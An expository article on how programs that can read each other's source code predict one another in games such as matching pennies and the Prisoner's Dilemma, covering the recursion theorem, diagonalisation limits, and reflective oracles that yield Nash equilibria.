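# How agents with probabilistic knowledge of each other's source code form stable beliefs about one another

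## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Two computer programs play one round of matching pennies. They show heads or tails at the same moment, and the first program wins if the sides match, while the second wins if they differ. Each program has the other's complete source code and unlimited time to choose. To choose well, the first program has to compute which side the second will show. But the second chooses by computing which side the first will show, which depends on what the first computes about the second. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) opens with this scene and points out that exact prediction on both sides leads to a contradiction. It quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who suggested in 1987 that a game might begin with the players exchanging Gödel numbers, integers that each encode a whole program.

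The problem involves both game theory, which studies what it is best to do when the result also depends on what others do, and computability theory, which studies which questions a program can answer at all. Classical game theory keeps the two fields apart by treating players as special objects that the description of a game has to list one by one. Fallenstein and colleagues object that a player is as ordinary a part of the world as a rock or a cloud, so an agent ought to be able to reason about another agent as it reasons about anything else. Asking whether it can, and what it would then believe, requires some vocabulary.

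### Two games

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. An agent is a player whose choices come from a program. In matching pennies the winner gets 1 and the loser 0 (the first agent's payoff stands first in each cell):

| | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
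| **First shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The other game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. Keeping silent is "cooperating" and confessing is "defecting":

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
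| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other agent defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it yields more whatever the other agent does, so an agent doesn't need to predict the other's action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. In matching pennies, by contrast, an agent's best action depends on what the other agent does, so it needs to predict that action.

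A best response is a strategy that maximises an agent's expected payoff given the other agents' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Matching pennies has none if each agent must choose one side with certainty, because whichever sides they choose, the loser would gain by switching. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action.

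Suppose the first agent shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q. The first agent then expects a payoff of q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so it prefers heads when q is above 1/2, prefers tails when q is below 1/2, and has no preference when q is exactly 1/2. The second agent expects 1 − p from heads and p from tails. Neither agent can gain by changing only when p = q = 1/2, and each then expects a payoff of 1/2. Real agents and learning agents rarely reach such a point exactly, so a looser notion is also used, the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's expected payoff is at most ε below what its best response would give. If the first agent shows heads with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.5, the second could raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.55 by always showing tails, while the first could gain nothing by changing, so the pair is an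 ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.05.

When a game lasts many rounds, a strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of play. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a policy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma too, visible source code lets a program make its action depend on the text of the other program. Open-source game theory studies this setting, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma as its main example. Each player submits a program, which determines that player's action. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, because no replacement can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects.

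### Programs that flip coins

A Turing machine is an idealised computer running one program. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols one at a time. For every ordinary program, there is a Turing machine that computes the same thing, and it never runs out of memory or time. A machine halts if it eventually stops, but it may instead run forever without giving an answer.

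A plain Turing machine always gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot carry out a mixed strategy. A probabilistic Turing machine can, because it has an extra tape of random bits. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes such a machine T by its conditional probabilities λ_T(a | x), where λ_T(a | x) is the probability that T outputs a on input x. For example, a machine that reads two random bits and outputs tails if both are 0 and heads otherwise has λ_T(heads) = 3/4. In a repeated game, x is the history so far, and the probability of a sequence of moves is the product of each move's probability given the moves before it.

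The probabilities of a machine's possible outputs can sum to less than 1. Suppose a machine reads one random bit, shows heads if the bit is 1, and otherwise runs forever without showing anything. It shows heads with probability 1/2 and tails with probability 0, and the remaining 1/2 is the probability that it never shows either. Wyeth and colleagues call such an incomplete set of probabilities a semimeasure. An agent that tries to predict this machine by running it may wait forever, and it can never conclude from the wait alone that no answer will come.

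### How two programs can contain each other's code

It is not obvious that two programs can each contain the other's full text. Pasting the second program into the first changes the first, so the second program's copy of it is out of date. Correcting that copy changes the second program, so the first program's copy must then be corrected, and so on without end.

Stephen Kleene found a way round this in 1938, now known as the second recursion theorem. Take any program T with two inputs, the text of some program and an ordinary input x. The theorem guarantees a one-input program R that does on x exactly what T would do on the text of R and x. In effect a programmer may write as though there were an instruction for fetching the program's own source code. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, calls this imaginary instruction "GetSelf" and proves the theorem by building R from three pieces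 that run one after another:

1. Piece A only prints a fixed text, the text of "B, then T".
2. Piece B takes the text of any program M and writes the text of a longer program, "print the text of M, then run M on it".
3. Piece T is the program that wanted R's source code in the first place.

When R runs, A prints the text of "B, then T" and passes it to B. B then writes a program that prints this text, runs B, and then runs T. The part that prints the text is A, so B has written "A, then B, then T", which is R itself. T receives this program's text as input, although R never had to store a complete copy of itself.

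The theorem has a simultaneous form for two agents, due to Raymond Smullyan. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) states it for any finite number of programs. If two behaviours f₁ and f₂ are each written as if both finished source codes were already available, then there are programs e₁ and e₂ such that, on every input x, e₁ does what f₁(e₁, e₂, x) prescribes and e₂ does what f₂(e₁, e₂, x) prescribes. A mechanical procedure finds these programs, and Imamura wrote a tool that carries it out for Python. The tool packs the templates of all the programs into one block of data, puts the same block into every file, and adds a function that rebuilds any of the files from the block, byte for byte.

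So we can safely suppose that each agent holds the other's code. A referee could also hand over the texts at the start, as in Binmore's exchange of Gödel numbers. The theorem provides a text to reason from but does not guarantee that the reasoning finishes. If two agents each simply run the other's code, neither ever finishes.

### Three reasons for not being sure

An agent's beliefs are the probabilities its program uses to predict what the other agent will do. An agent can be uncertain for quite different reasons.

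An agent can be uncertain about what another agent will do for three reasons. First, it may not know which program the other agent runs. It then needs a prior, a probability for each program the other might be running, which it revises as it sees moves or pieces of code. Second, it may know the program but not its output, because nobody has done the calculation or because the calculation cannot be done. Third, the program may make random choices, in which case even a perfect analysis of its text gives only a probability for each output.

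Suppose the first agent in matching pennies thinks its opponent is equally likely to run program F or program G. F flips a fair coin. G shows heads if the result of a certain long calculation is even. The agent has not finished the calculation and gives "even" a probability of 0.8. Its probability that the opponent shows heads is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, so the agent shows heads too. This probability combines three kinds of uncertainty. The agent does not know which program it faces, but could find out by reading the opponent's source code. If it faces G, finishing the calculation would move the 0.8 to 1 or 0. If it faces F, the probability of heads stays at 0.5 however much the agent reads or computes.

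As Fallenstein and colleagues describe it, the ideal reasoner of standard decision theory may be unsure which of several possible worlds it is in, but it can deduce exactly what each of its actions would bring about in any given world. This assumption is a tolerable simplification when an agent faces a storm or a roulette wheel, but it fails when the agent faces another agent that reasons about it in turn.

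Game theorists also disagree about what the probabilities in a mixed strategy represent. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) describes two readings. On the traditional one, the player uses a randomising device to choose. On the more recent one, the player makes a definite choice without randomising, and the probabilities express the other players' uncertainty about it. The second reading is hard to apply when source code is visible, because an agent that could read a deterministic program and work out its output would have no uncertainty for the probabilities to express. Wyeth and colleagues use probabilistic Turing machines to represent both an agent's uncertainty and deliberate randomising.

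### When beliefs count as stable

Two agents have stable beliefs about each other when those beliefs pass three tests.

Each agent must act optimally given its beliefs. Suppose an agent wants to match its opponent's coin and believes the opponent will show heads with probability 0.65. If the agent shows tails, it violates this requirement, whatever the opponent does.

The beliefs must also fit how the other agent actually behaves. In a single round between two players, the strictest version of this requirement is that the beliefs are correct. If both agents play best responses to correct beliefs about each other's strategies, the result is a Nash equilibrium by definition. Critics of Nash equilibrium, with Tan and Werlang (1988) among the earliest, have asked how players who choose simultaneously could form correct beliefs. Reading each other's source code would be one way, if reading it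 were enough to predict what the other will do. For repeated games, Wyeth and colleagues use a weaker condition called a grain of truth. It requires that an agent's beliefs not give probability zero to anything that has a real chance of happening, and that the agent's best strategy, given those beliefs, belong to the class of strategies under consideration.

Lastly, further evidence must not overturn the beliefs. Suppose the second agent in repeated matching pennies alternates heads, tails, heads, tails, and the first agent gives 0.9 to "fair coin" and 0.1 to "alternates, starting with heads". The first agent's beliefs give the truth some probability, and it acts on them sensibly, but they do not last. Ten rounds of alternation are 1,024 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so the agent's probability for the second rises from 0.1 to about 0.99. The second agent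 has lost every round, which is evidence against whatever belief led it to alternate. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that in an infinitely repeated game where everyone sees every move, agents that act optimally on beliefs with a grain of truth eventually play nearly as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In a single round there is no history, so an agent's evidence is the other agent's code and whatever it can calculate from that code. A belief that would change after another minute of computing is therefore also unstable.

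Game theorists more often start from common knowledge of rationality, which means that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. This assumption is neither necessary nor sufficient for a Nash equilibrium.

### The choices a modeller has to make

Someone who wants to build a pair of agents with stable beliefs has to settle the following questions, in roughly this order:

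1. Can one agent simply compute what the other will do? Where it can, for instance against a program that ignores its opponent, there is no loop to close.
2. If it cannot, what closes the loop? One candidate is a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device, and that may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the question.
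3. Which programs might the other agent be running, and how probable is each before any evidence comes in?
4. Should an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose?
5. With the full source code in hand, should the agent predict by proving facts about the code or by running it?
6. How much of the code does each agent see? A transparency map makes this exact by stating what belief an agent receives when its opponent submits a given program.
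7. What does the finished model assume that the agents know in common, and how does that compare with common knowledge of rationality?
8. How much of the result is left when the agents have limited time and memory?

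## Testing whether one agent can compute what the other will do

Before adding oracles or priors to a model, a modeller should check whether the model needs them. The test is whether each agent, given the other's code, could always compute the other's action correctly and still make its own move. If both agents can, each one's belief is just the result of a calculation. If only one can, the model needs a theory of belief only for the agent that can't. Most pairs in which both agents reason about each other fail the test, and how they fail determines what has to change in the model.

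### Predictions that contradict each other

Mutual prediction fails most clearly in matching pennies. One agent, the matcher, wins when the two sides match, and the other, the mismatcher, wins when they differ. Both programs are deterministic, so each shows either heads or tails. If the matcher shows heads, the mismatcher predicts this and shows tails. But the matcher predicts that in turn and shows tails, contradicting the assumption that it shows heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction with the sides swapped. Fallenstein and colleagues trace the problem to one assumption, that a player can work out its opponent's action from the opponent's source code.

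In a game where both agents win by matching, a prediction of heads-heads or of tails-tails would be correct if both agents believed it. But they have no basis for expecting one rather than the other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss an earlier proposal to define play by such "fixed points", combinations of actions that agree with everyone's predictions. They object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the proposal doesn't amount to an algorithm.

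A cleverer method of prediction would not remove the contradiction. Suppose somebody offers a program P that reads the text of any program and always stops with the side that program will show. We can then write a program D that works as follows:

1. D fetches its own text, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows.
2. D runs P on that text.
3. If P outputs heads, D shows tails. If P outputs tails, D shows heads.

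Suppose a program P predicts what any program will do from its source code. Diagonalisation shows that P can't be perfect, by building a program D that runs P on D's own source code and then does the opposite of what P predicts. Any prediction P makes about D is therefore wrong. P can avoid the error only by running forever on D's source code, and then D also runs forever, because it is waiting for P to finish. So every predictor either gets some program wrong or fails to answer about some program.

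A serious player could submit D in matching pennies. D does the opposite of what P predicts, which is what the mismatcher should do if the matcher relies on P.

### Programs that run each other

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which every program receives its opponent's code as data. A program could simulate what its opponent does when given the program's code, then pick the best reply.

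Suppose two programs, A and B, each try to predict the other by simulating it. A starts running B on A's text. The simulated B starts running A on B's text, that simulated A starts running B again, and so on. No copy can finish before the copy inside it finishes, and there is no innermost copy. Neither program ever makes a prediction, so no contradiction arises. Two agents that both want to match each other's actions would get stuck in the same way, even though their predictions could have agreed.

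Open-source game theory often excludes programs that could simulate each other forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* assumes a "mutually halting" set of programs, in which every program halts and outputs an action when given any member of the set as input. A program that always runs its opponent would never halt against its own copy, so it can't belong to such a set. The assumption is reasonable for studying the remaining programs, but it leaves open how two simulators could predict each other.

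Howard required each program to answer within a fixed time. Suppose A and B each simulate the other for N steps and show heads if the simulation hasn't finished by then. B needs more than N steps, because it spends N of them simulating A, so A's simulation of B doesn't finish. B's simulation of A doesn't finish for the same reason, and both show heads. Each agent produces an answer but learns only that the other takes more than N steps. The mismatcher loses, though it would have won by showing tails.

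Without a time limit, the game needs a rule for programs that never answer. Suppose the referee enters heads for any such program. The matcher can then win every time by running the mismatcher's code and copying its answer. If the mismatcher never answers, neither does the matcher, so the referee enters heads for both and the matcher still wins. If the referee instead entered heads for a matcher that never answers and tails for a mismatcher that never answers, the mismatcher could win every time by a similar method. Whether an agent has a program that always wins can therefore depend on a rule that most descriptions of the game leave out. The referee would also have to know that a program will never answer, which no program can work out in general.

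### Why a halting oracle does not help

One might deal with programs that run forever by giving the agents a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop on a given input. An agent with this oracle can predict any ordinary program. The agent checks whether the program will stop, runs it if so, and otherwise knows that the program will never act.

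The difficulty returns when the opponent also has the oracle, because the oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, not programs that consult it. No other program can use the oracle to predict all such opponents either. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), a research centre at Oxford, explained why when it announced later work on the problem. The opponent could use its oracle to find out what the first program, using its own oracle, predicts the opponent will do, and then do the opposite. This is program D again, except that both P and D can now consult the oracle.

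A stronger oracle could answer questions about machines that have the halting oracle, so an agent with the stronger oracle could predict an opponent that had only the halting oracle. But if both agents had the stronger oracle, the same construction would defeat them. The argument works for any oracle that gives fixed answers and that both agents can use, so giving both of them a stronger oracle of this kind never solves the problem. The argument does not cover an oracle that answers some questions at random.

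### What Binmore, Anderlini and Canning concluded

In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) asked what a perfectly rational player would be if the player were a Turing machine. A universal Turing machine can run any program from its text, so a machine that has the Gödel number encoding its opponent's program can reproduce the opponent's behaviour step by step. But Binmore argued that it cannot predict its opponents perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

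An observer outside the game can run A against B, and if both programs stop, the observer learns what they do. When A itself is the observer, it also has to predict its own calculation. Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal. *Common reasoning in games* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2014) interprets that conclusion as based on the infinite regress of machines simulating one another. If so, the argument applies only to prediction by simulation, and an agent might conceivably find its best response without running its opponent.

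Luca Anderlini proved in 1990 that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. In matching pennies, a program that matches every opponent and a program that mismatches every opponent can't both exist, because if they played each other, their pennies would have to show both the same side and different sides. This holds whether the agents predict each other by simulation, by proving theorems or by any other method.

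Anderlini's result holds even when every opponent is an economically optimising machine, so ruling out perverse or badly written opponents is not enough to avoid it. According to Anderlini, this is because no machine can always decide whether another player is rational.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, found restrictions under which rational play is possible. Two agents use computable algorithms that are common knowledge. If the opponents all use rational algorithms and the games belong to what Canning calls a natural subset of solvable games, each agent can act rationally, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Canning restricts the games as well as the opponents, which may be why the result is positive, unlike Anderlini's. Rational play is also possible on many other domains (collections of games and opposing algorithms), but each domain needs its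 own solution algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

An agent built on Canning's result therefore needs to face the kind of opponent it was built for. Binmore had already objected to this kind of limitation. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares a player who can only cope with opponents that reason in the same way to an "unlucky" bridge expert, who usually loses but explains that the play was correct and would have won if the others had played correctly too. Binmore thought that a rational player should also be able to exploit bad play. Canning's theorem makes this demand hard to meet, because the more kinds of opponent an agent has to handle, the less likely it is that one algorithm can handle them all.

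### Best responses that no program can play

In repeated games, an agent with an accurate description of its opponent may still be unable to compute a best response. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, by Nachbar and Zame, shows that some repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, have computable strategies to which no computable strategy is a best response. However, in a discounted game, where later payoffs count for less, an agent facing a known computable strategy can get as close as it likes to the best payoff by planning far enough ahead and ignoring later payoffs.

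That way out is not available when the payoff is the long-run average, because no finite number of rounds affects it. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) proves that, with this payoff, every non-trivial game has a computable strategy that has a best response but no computable best response. In the proof, the second player alternates test rounds with reward rounds. The first player's move in a test round serves as an answer to a question about some Turing machine, and the second player cooperates forever only if all the answers are right. The diagonal argument again shows that no program can get them all right. If one could, we could build a Turing machine that runs the program, looks up its answer about that same machine, and then does whatever makes the answer wrong.

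An agent might try to avoid prediction by computing a Nash equilibrium and playing its part. Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, showed that no algorithm can find an equilibrium for every finite game with computable payoffs, even though every such game has an equilibrium in computable strategies.

A related problem arises when an agent is unsure which strategy its opponent uses. The usual design gives the agent a long list of possible strategies and has it choose the best reply to the list as a whole. As the Future of Humanity Institute explains, that best reply is usually not on the list. If the modeller adds it so that agents can take each other's actual reasoning into account, the best reply to the longer list is again missing from it. The model then violates the grain-of-truth condition, because each agent, by playing optimally, does something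 the other had ruled out.

### When direct prediction works

The simplest opponent to predict is one that ignores its input. Two such programs can play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Barasz and colleagues call them CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each has a single instruction, which returns its fixed action. An agent can predict either one by running its code, without first establishing that it ignores its input. That code never calls the agent's own program, so the regress never starts.

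An agent can also predict an opponent that stops within a known time, if the agent has more time. Suppose the opponent must answer within 1,000 steps and the agent has 100,000. The agent can run the opponent in full and still have time to choose, even if the opponent uses all 1,000 steps trying to simulate the agent. The opponent cannot run the agent in full. In matching pennies, the agent always beats a deterministic opponent, but the opponent can protect itself by flipping a fair coin that the agent cannot see.

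Being predictable is not always a disadvantage. Howard describes a fast program called TAT-FOR-TAT, which forecasts what a slower opponent will do in the Prisoner's Dilemma and then does the same. Under the payoffs given earlier, a slower program earns 3 by cooperating with TAT-FOR-TAT and 1 by defecting. It should therefore cooperate, even though defection strictly dominates cooperation in the original game.

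If the rules require only that each program stop eventually, a program can simulate its opponent for N steps and defect if the opponent hasn't finished. Programs with a larger N can predict more opponents. For every program in this hierarchy, another can predict its moves, so speed does not produce a final winner.

Other models assume that only one agent can predict the other. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn its action before choosing its own. The other player doesn't know whether it has been simulated, because the first player chooses the probability of simulation. Prediction is also one-sided in standard learning theory. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if the game and all the opponents' strategies are computable, a single Turing machine can simulate everything that one agent faces. This works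 because the agent is not part of what it simulates, and it fails when the opponents are agents of the same kind, each trying to simulate the first.

### Reading the symptoms

A model that fails the test usually shows one of three symptoms, and each points to an assumption that the modeller has to relax:

| Symptom | What happens in the model | Assumption to relax |
|---|---|---|
| Non-termination | Each program waits for its simulation of the other to finish | To predict a program, an agent must run all of its reasoning |
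| Contradiction | No combination of definite actions agrees with everyone's predictions | Every prediction must name one definite action |
| Best response outside the set | The best reply to the listed strategies is not on the list | A fixed list of ordinary programs contains every strategy worth considering |

To avoid non-termination, the agents can use simulations that stop at random, or prove facts about the code instead of running it. To avoid contradiction, they can use an oracle that sometimes answers at random. When the best response falls outside the set, the modeller can look for a larger class of strategies that contains its own best responses, accept nearly optimal responses, or restrict the opponents as Canning did.

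Fixing one problem can expose another, so it is worth repeating the test after each fix. When the matcher and the mismatcher simulate each other, neither stops. A time limit makes them stop, but whichever sides they then show, one agent loses and would have done better to show the other side. This contradiction also existed without the time limit, but neither program got far enough to reach it.

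## Making mutual prediction consistent with a reflective oracle

A predictor that must name one action fails against program D, which runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite. A predictor avoids this failure if it instead answers questions about probabilities and may answer at random in one narrow case. In 2015 Fallenstein and colleagues defined a hypothetical device of this kind, the reflective oracle. Two agents that consult the same reflective oracle can hold exact beliefs about each other without contradiction. If each also acts optimally on those beliefs, they play a Nash equilibrium.

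### What the oracle has to get right

The oracle takes the text of a program M and a threshold t, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than t, giving 1 for yes and 0 for no. M may flip coins and consult the oracle, even about itself.

For now, consider only programs that halt with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it answers every question about such programs as follows:

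| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above t | Always 1 |
| Below t | Always 0 |
| Exactly t | 1 or 0, at random, with any probabilities |

The left column gives the probability when M runs with this same oracle, so the oracle's answers help determine the facts they describe. Halting oracles are different, because whether an ordinary program halts doesn't depend on any oracle's answers. A reflective oracle must be consistent, meaning that its answers are correct when programs act on them. More than one oracle can meet this condition, and they can give different answers to the same question.

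Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, even when a program repeats a query. A list of the probabilities of the answer 1 for every query therefore describes an oracle completely. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) keeps this rule but applies the oracle to predicting bit sequences instead.

A program can use the oracle to estimate another program's probability as precisely as it likes. It first queries the threshold 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to less than a thousandth. If a threshold equals the true probability, the answer may be random, but the search still converges on the right value because that value is an endpoint of both halves. The program can never establish that the probability exactly equals a threshold, and Wyeth and colleagues give this as the reason diagonalisation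 fails here. To reliably do the opposite of a prediction, a program would need a definite answer at the exact point where the oracle may give a random one.

### The liar program

The simplest version of program D is a liar program L, which queries the oracle about whether L outputs 1 with probability above 0.5 and then outputs the opposite of the answer.

Fixed answers fail here too. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) point out in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that letting the oracle give either answer about programs that loop doesn't help, because L always stops.

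Now let a reflective oracle answer 1 to L's question with probability x. L then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is above 0.5, L outputs 1 with probability below 0.5. The oracle should always answer 0, so x should be 0, which is a contradiction.
- If x is below 0.5, L outputs 1 with probability above 0.5. The oracle should always answer 1, so x should be 1, which is also a contradiction.
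- If x is exactly 0.5, L outputs 1 with probability 0.5. This equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer at random, and x = 0.5 is allowed.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer L's question by flipping a fair coin. It cannot randomize at other thresholds. If a program asks whether L outputs 1 with probability above 0.4, the oracle must answer yes, and if the threshold is 0.6, it must answer no.

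The oracle's random answer is not always a fair coin flip. Suppose another liar asks about the threshold 0.3 instead of 0.5 and also outputs the opposite of the answer. The same three cases show that it must output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7. When the probability being asked about equals the threshold, the definition lets the oracle answer 1 with any probability, but consistency often allows only one value.

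### An agent that asks one question

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent with two actions, 0 and 1. The agent has a model of the world, which is a program that takes an action and returns what would happen if the agent took it. The model can flip coins to represent the agent's uncertainty, and it can contain other agents. The agent's payoffs are fractions between 0 and 1. (Any finite set of fractional payoffs can be rescaled to fit this range without changing which action is best.)

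The agent can't simply run the model many times and average the payoffs, because other agents in the model might do the same and the regress would return. Instead, the agent asks the oracle about a coin, which is a program E that does the following:

1. E runs the model with action 1 and records the payoff u(1).
2. E runs the model with action 0 and records the payoff u(0).
3. E outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, and otherwise outputs 0.

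The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, without ever running E itself. It takes action 1 if the oracle answers 1 and action 0 if the oracle answers 0.

The formula turns a comparison of payoffs into a comparison of a probability with 1/2. The difference u(1) − u(0) lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving gives a number between 0 and 1. Averaged over all the randomness in the model, E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The oracle must then answer 1, and the agent takes action 1. If action 0 has the higher expected payoff, the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes action 0. If both actions have the same expected payoff, E outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then optimal.

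Suppose action 0 earns the agent $20 and action 1 earns $15. Dividing by 20 gives payoffs of 1 and 0.75, so E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent earns $20.

Wyeth and colleagues explain that the agent can't simply use the oracle to estimate each action's expected payoff and pick the larger, because this method fails when the actions tie. However precise the estimates are, they never show that the true values are equal, so an agent that waits until one action is clearly better will never act. Ties are to be expected here, since an agent in matching pennies faces one at the equilibrium.

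The agent's program is a single oracle call, so it always halts, and other agents' models can safely run it. When two such agents meet, the first agent's coin contains the second agent, whose program queries the oracle about the second agent's coin, which contains the first agent. The recursion theorem guarantees that programs can refer to each other in this way. No program has to run through this loop, because the oracle answers questions about a coin without the coin being run.

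The model calculates each action's outcome while holding the other agents' behaviour fixed. This follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. An agent that also treated its choice as evidence about similar agents would need a different calculation.

### Matching pennies in numbers

Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails. The matcher shows heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q.

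Using the earlier expected payoffs for this game, the matcher's coin outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q, and the mismatcher's coin outputs 1 with probability ((1 − p) − p + 1)/2 = 1 − p. But p and q are also the probabilities that the oracle answers 1 to the two agents' questions, so each constrains the other.

If q were above 1/2, the oracle's answer would always make the matcher show heads, so p would be 1. The mismatcher's coin would then have probability 0, so q would be 0, which contradicts the assumption. If q were below 1/2, p would be 0, the mismatcher's coin would have probability 1, and q would be 1, another contradiction. So q must be 1/2. The mismatcher can randomise only if its coin's probability, 1 − p, is exactly at the threshold of 1/2, so p is 1/2 too. Both agents therefore show heads with probability 1/2, as in the game's Nash equilibrium.

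Each agent's belief about the probabilities of the other's moves is exactly right. The matcher asks the oracle how the mismatcher's program behaves in general, but the mismatcher's actual move comes from a separate call with fresh randomness, so the matcher learns nothing about which side the mismatcher will show this time. An agent can therefore know everything about its opponent's code and still play the game, which Binmore thought impossible for a Turing machine that predicts perfectly.

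Suppose the matcher now earns 1 for matching on heads but only 1/2 for matching on tails. It expects q from heads and (1 − q)/2 from tails, and these are equal when q is 1/3. The mismatcher's payoffs stay the same, so p is still 1/2. The only consistent oracle therefore makes the mismatcher show heads a third of the time, even though only the matcher's payoffs have changed. The mismatcher is indifferent between the two sides, so it has no reason to prefer 1/3 to any other probability. The oracle has to supply that number because with any other, the matcher would stop randomising and the oracle's answers would become inconsistent. Players who randomise in a mixed equilibrium are always indifferent in this way, but game theory usually leaves open where the right probabilities come from.

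### The equivalence with Nash equilibrium

The same reasoning applies to any number of agents. Suppose n agents of this design play a game in which each has two actions, and the oracle answers 1 to agent i's question with probability s_i. Agent i then takes action 1 with probability s_i. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the n questions the agents ask.

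A mixed strategy is a best response if it never uses an action that does worse than another. With two actions, the agent must always take the better one if one is strictly better, and may mix in any way if they tie. The definition of a reflective oracle imposes the same requirements on the oracle's answer about the agent's coin. So the oracle is reflective on all n questions exactly when all n agents are playing best responses.

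In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let 1 mean cooperating, and divide the payoffs given earlier by 5. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, an agent expects 3q/5 from cooperating and (4q + 1)/5 from defecting, so its coin outputs 1 with probability (4 − q)/10. This probability is between 0.3 and 0.4 for every q, so every reflective oracle must answer 0, and both agents defect.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. Take any equilibrium and let the oracle answer each agent's question with that agent's equilibrium probability. By the theorem, this oracle is reflective on those questions. Its answers to all other questions may be wrong, but Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that we can repair an oracle's answers to any chosen set of questions without changing the rest. The oracle stays reflective on the agents' questions after the repair, because in an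 ordinary game the agents' coins query the oracle only about one another.

Mutual prediction of this kind therefore gives exactly the Nash equilibria. Critics of Nash equilibrium had objected that it lacked an explanation of how players could come to have correct beliefs about each other. Mutual prediction provides one, but it depends on a reflective oracle, which no one could build in full.

### The oracle chooses the equilibrium

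Matching pennies and the Prisoner's Dilemma each have one equilibrium, so all reflective oracles agree about them. Now suppose two agents each get 1 if they show the same side and 0 otherwise. The first agent's coin outputs 1 with probability q and the second's with probability p. There are three consistent possibilities:

| Both agents show heads with probability | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|
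| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |

A single program can have the same ambiguity. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* describes a program that asks a reflective oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The oracle can answer yes with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, but no other probability.

Nothing in the agents' code or payoffs favours heads over tails. With one reflective oracle, each agent learns from the oracle that the other will show heads, so it shows heads too. With a different reflective oracle, both would show tails, or both would flip coins and fail to match half the time. In every case both agents act optimally on correct beliefs, so which equilibrium they reach depends on the oracle.

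This is also why the agents need the same oracle. If the first agent's oracle settles on heads and the second agent's oracle settles on tails, each agent is certain that the other will match it, but they mismatch every time. Whether it is fair to assume a shared oracle depends on what the agents know in common. This question comes up again in the comparison with common knowledge of rationality.

The choice of oracle can leave both agents worse off even when they don't randomise. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Suppose each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other does. Hunting stag is better only if the other hunter does so with probability above 3/4. There is a reflective oracle on which both hunt hare, and another on which both hunt stag. With the first, each hunter gets 3 instead of 4, and neither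 can do better by changing alone.

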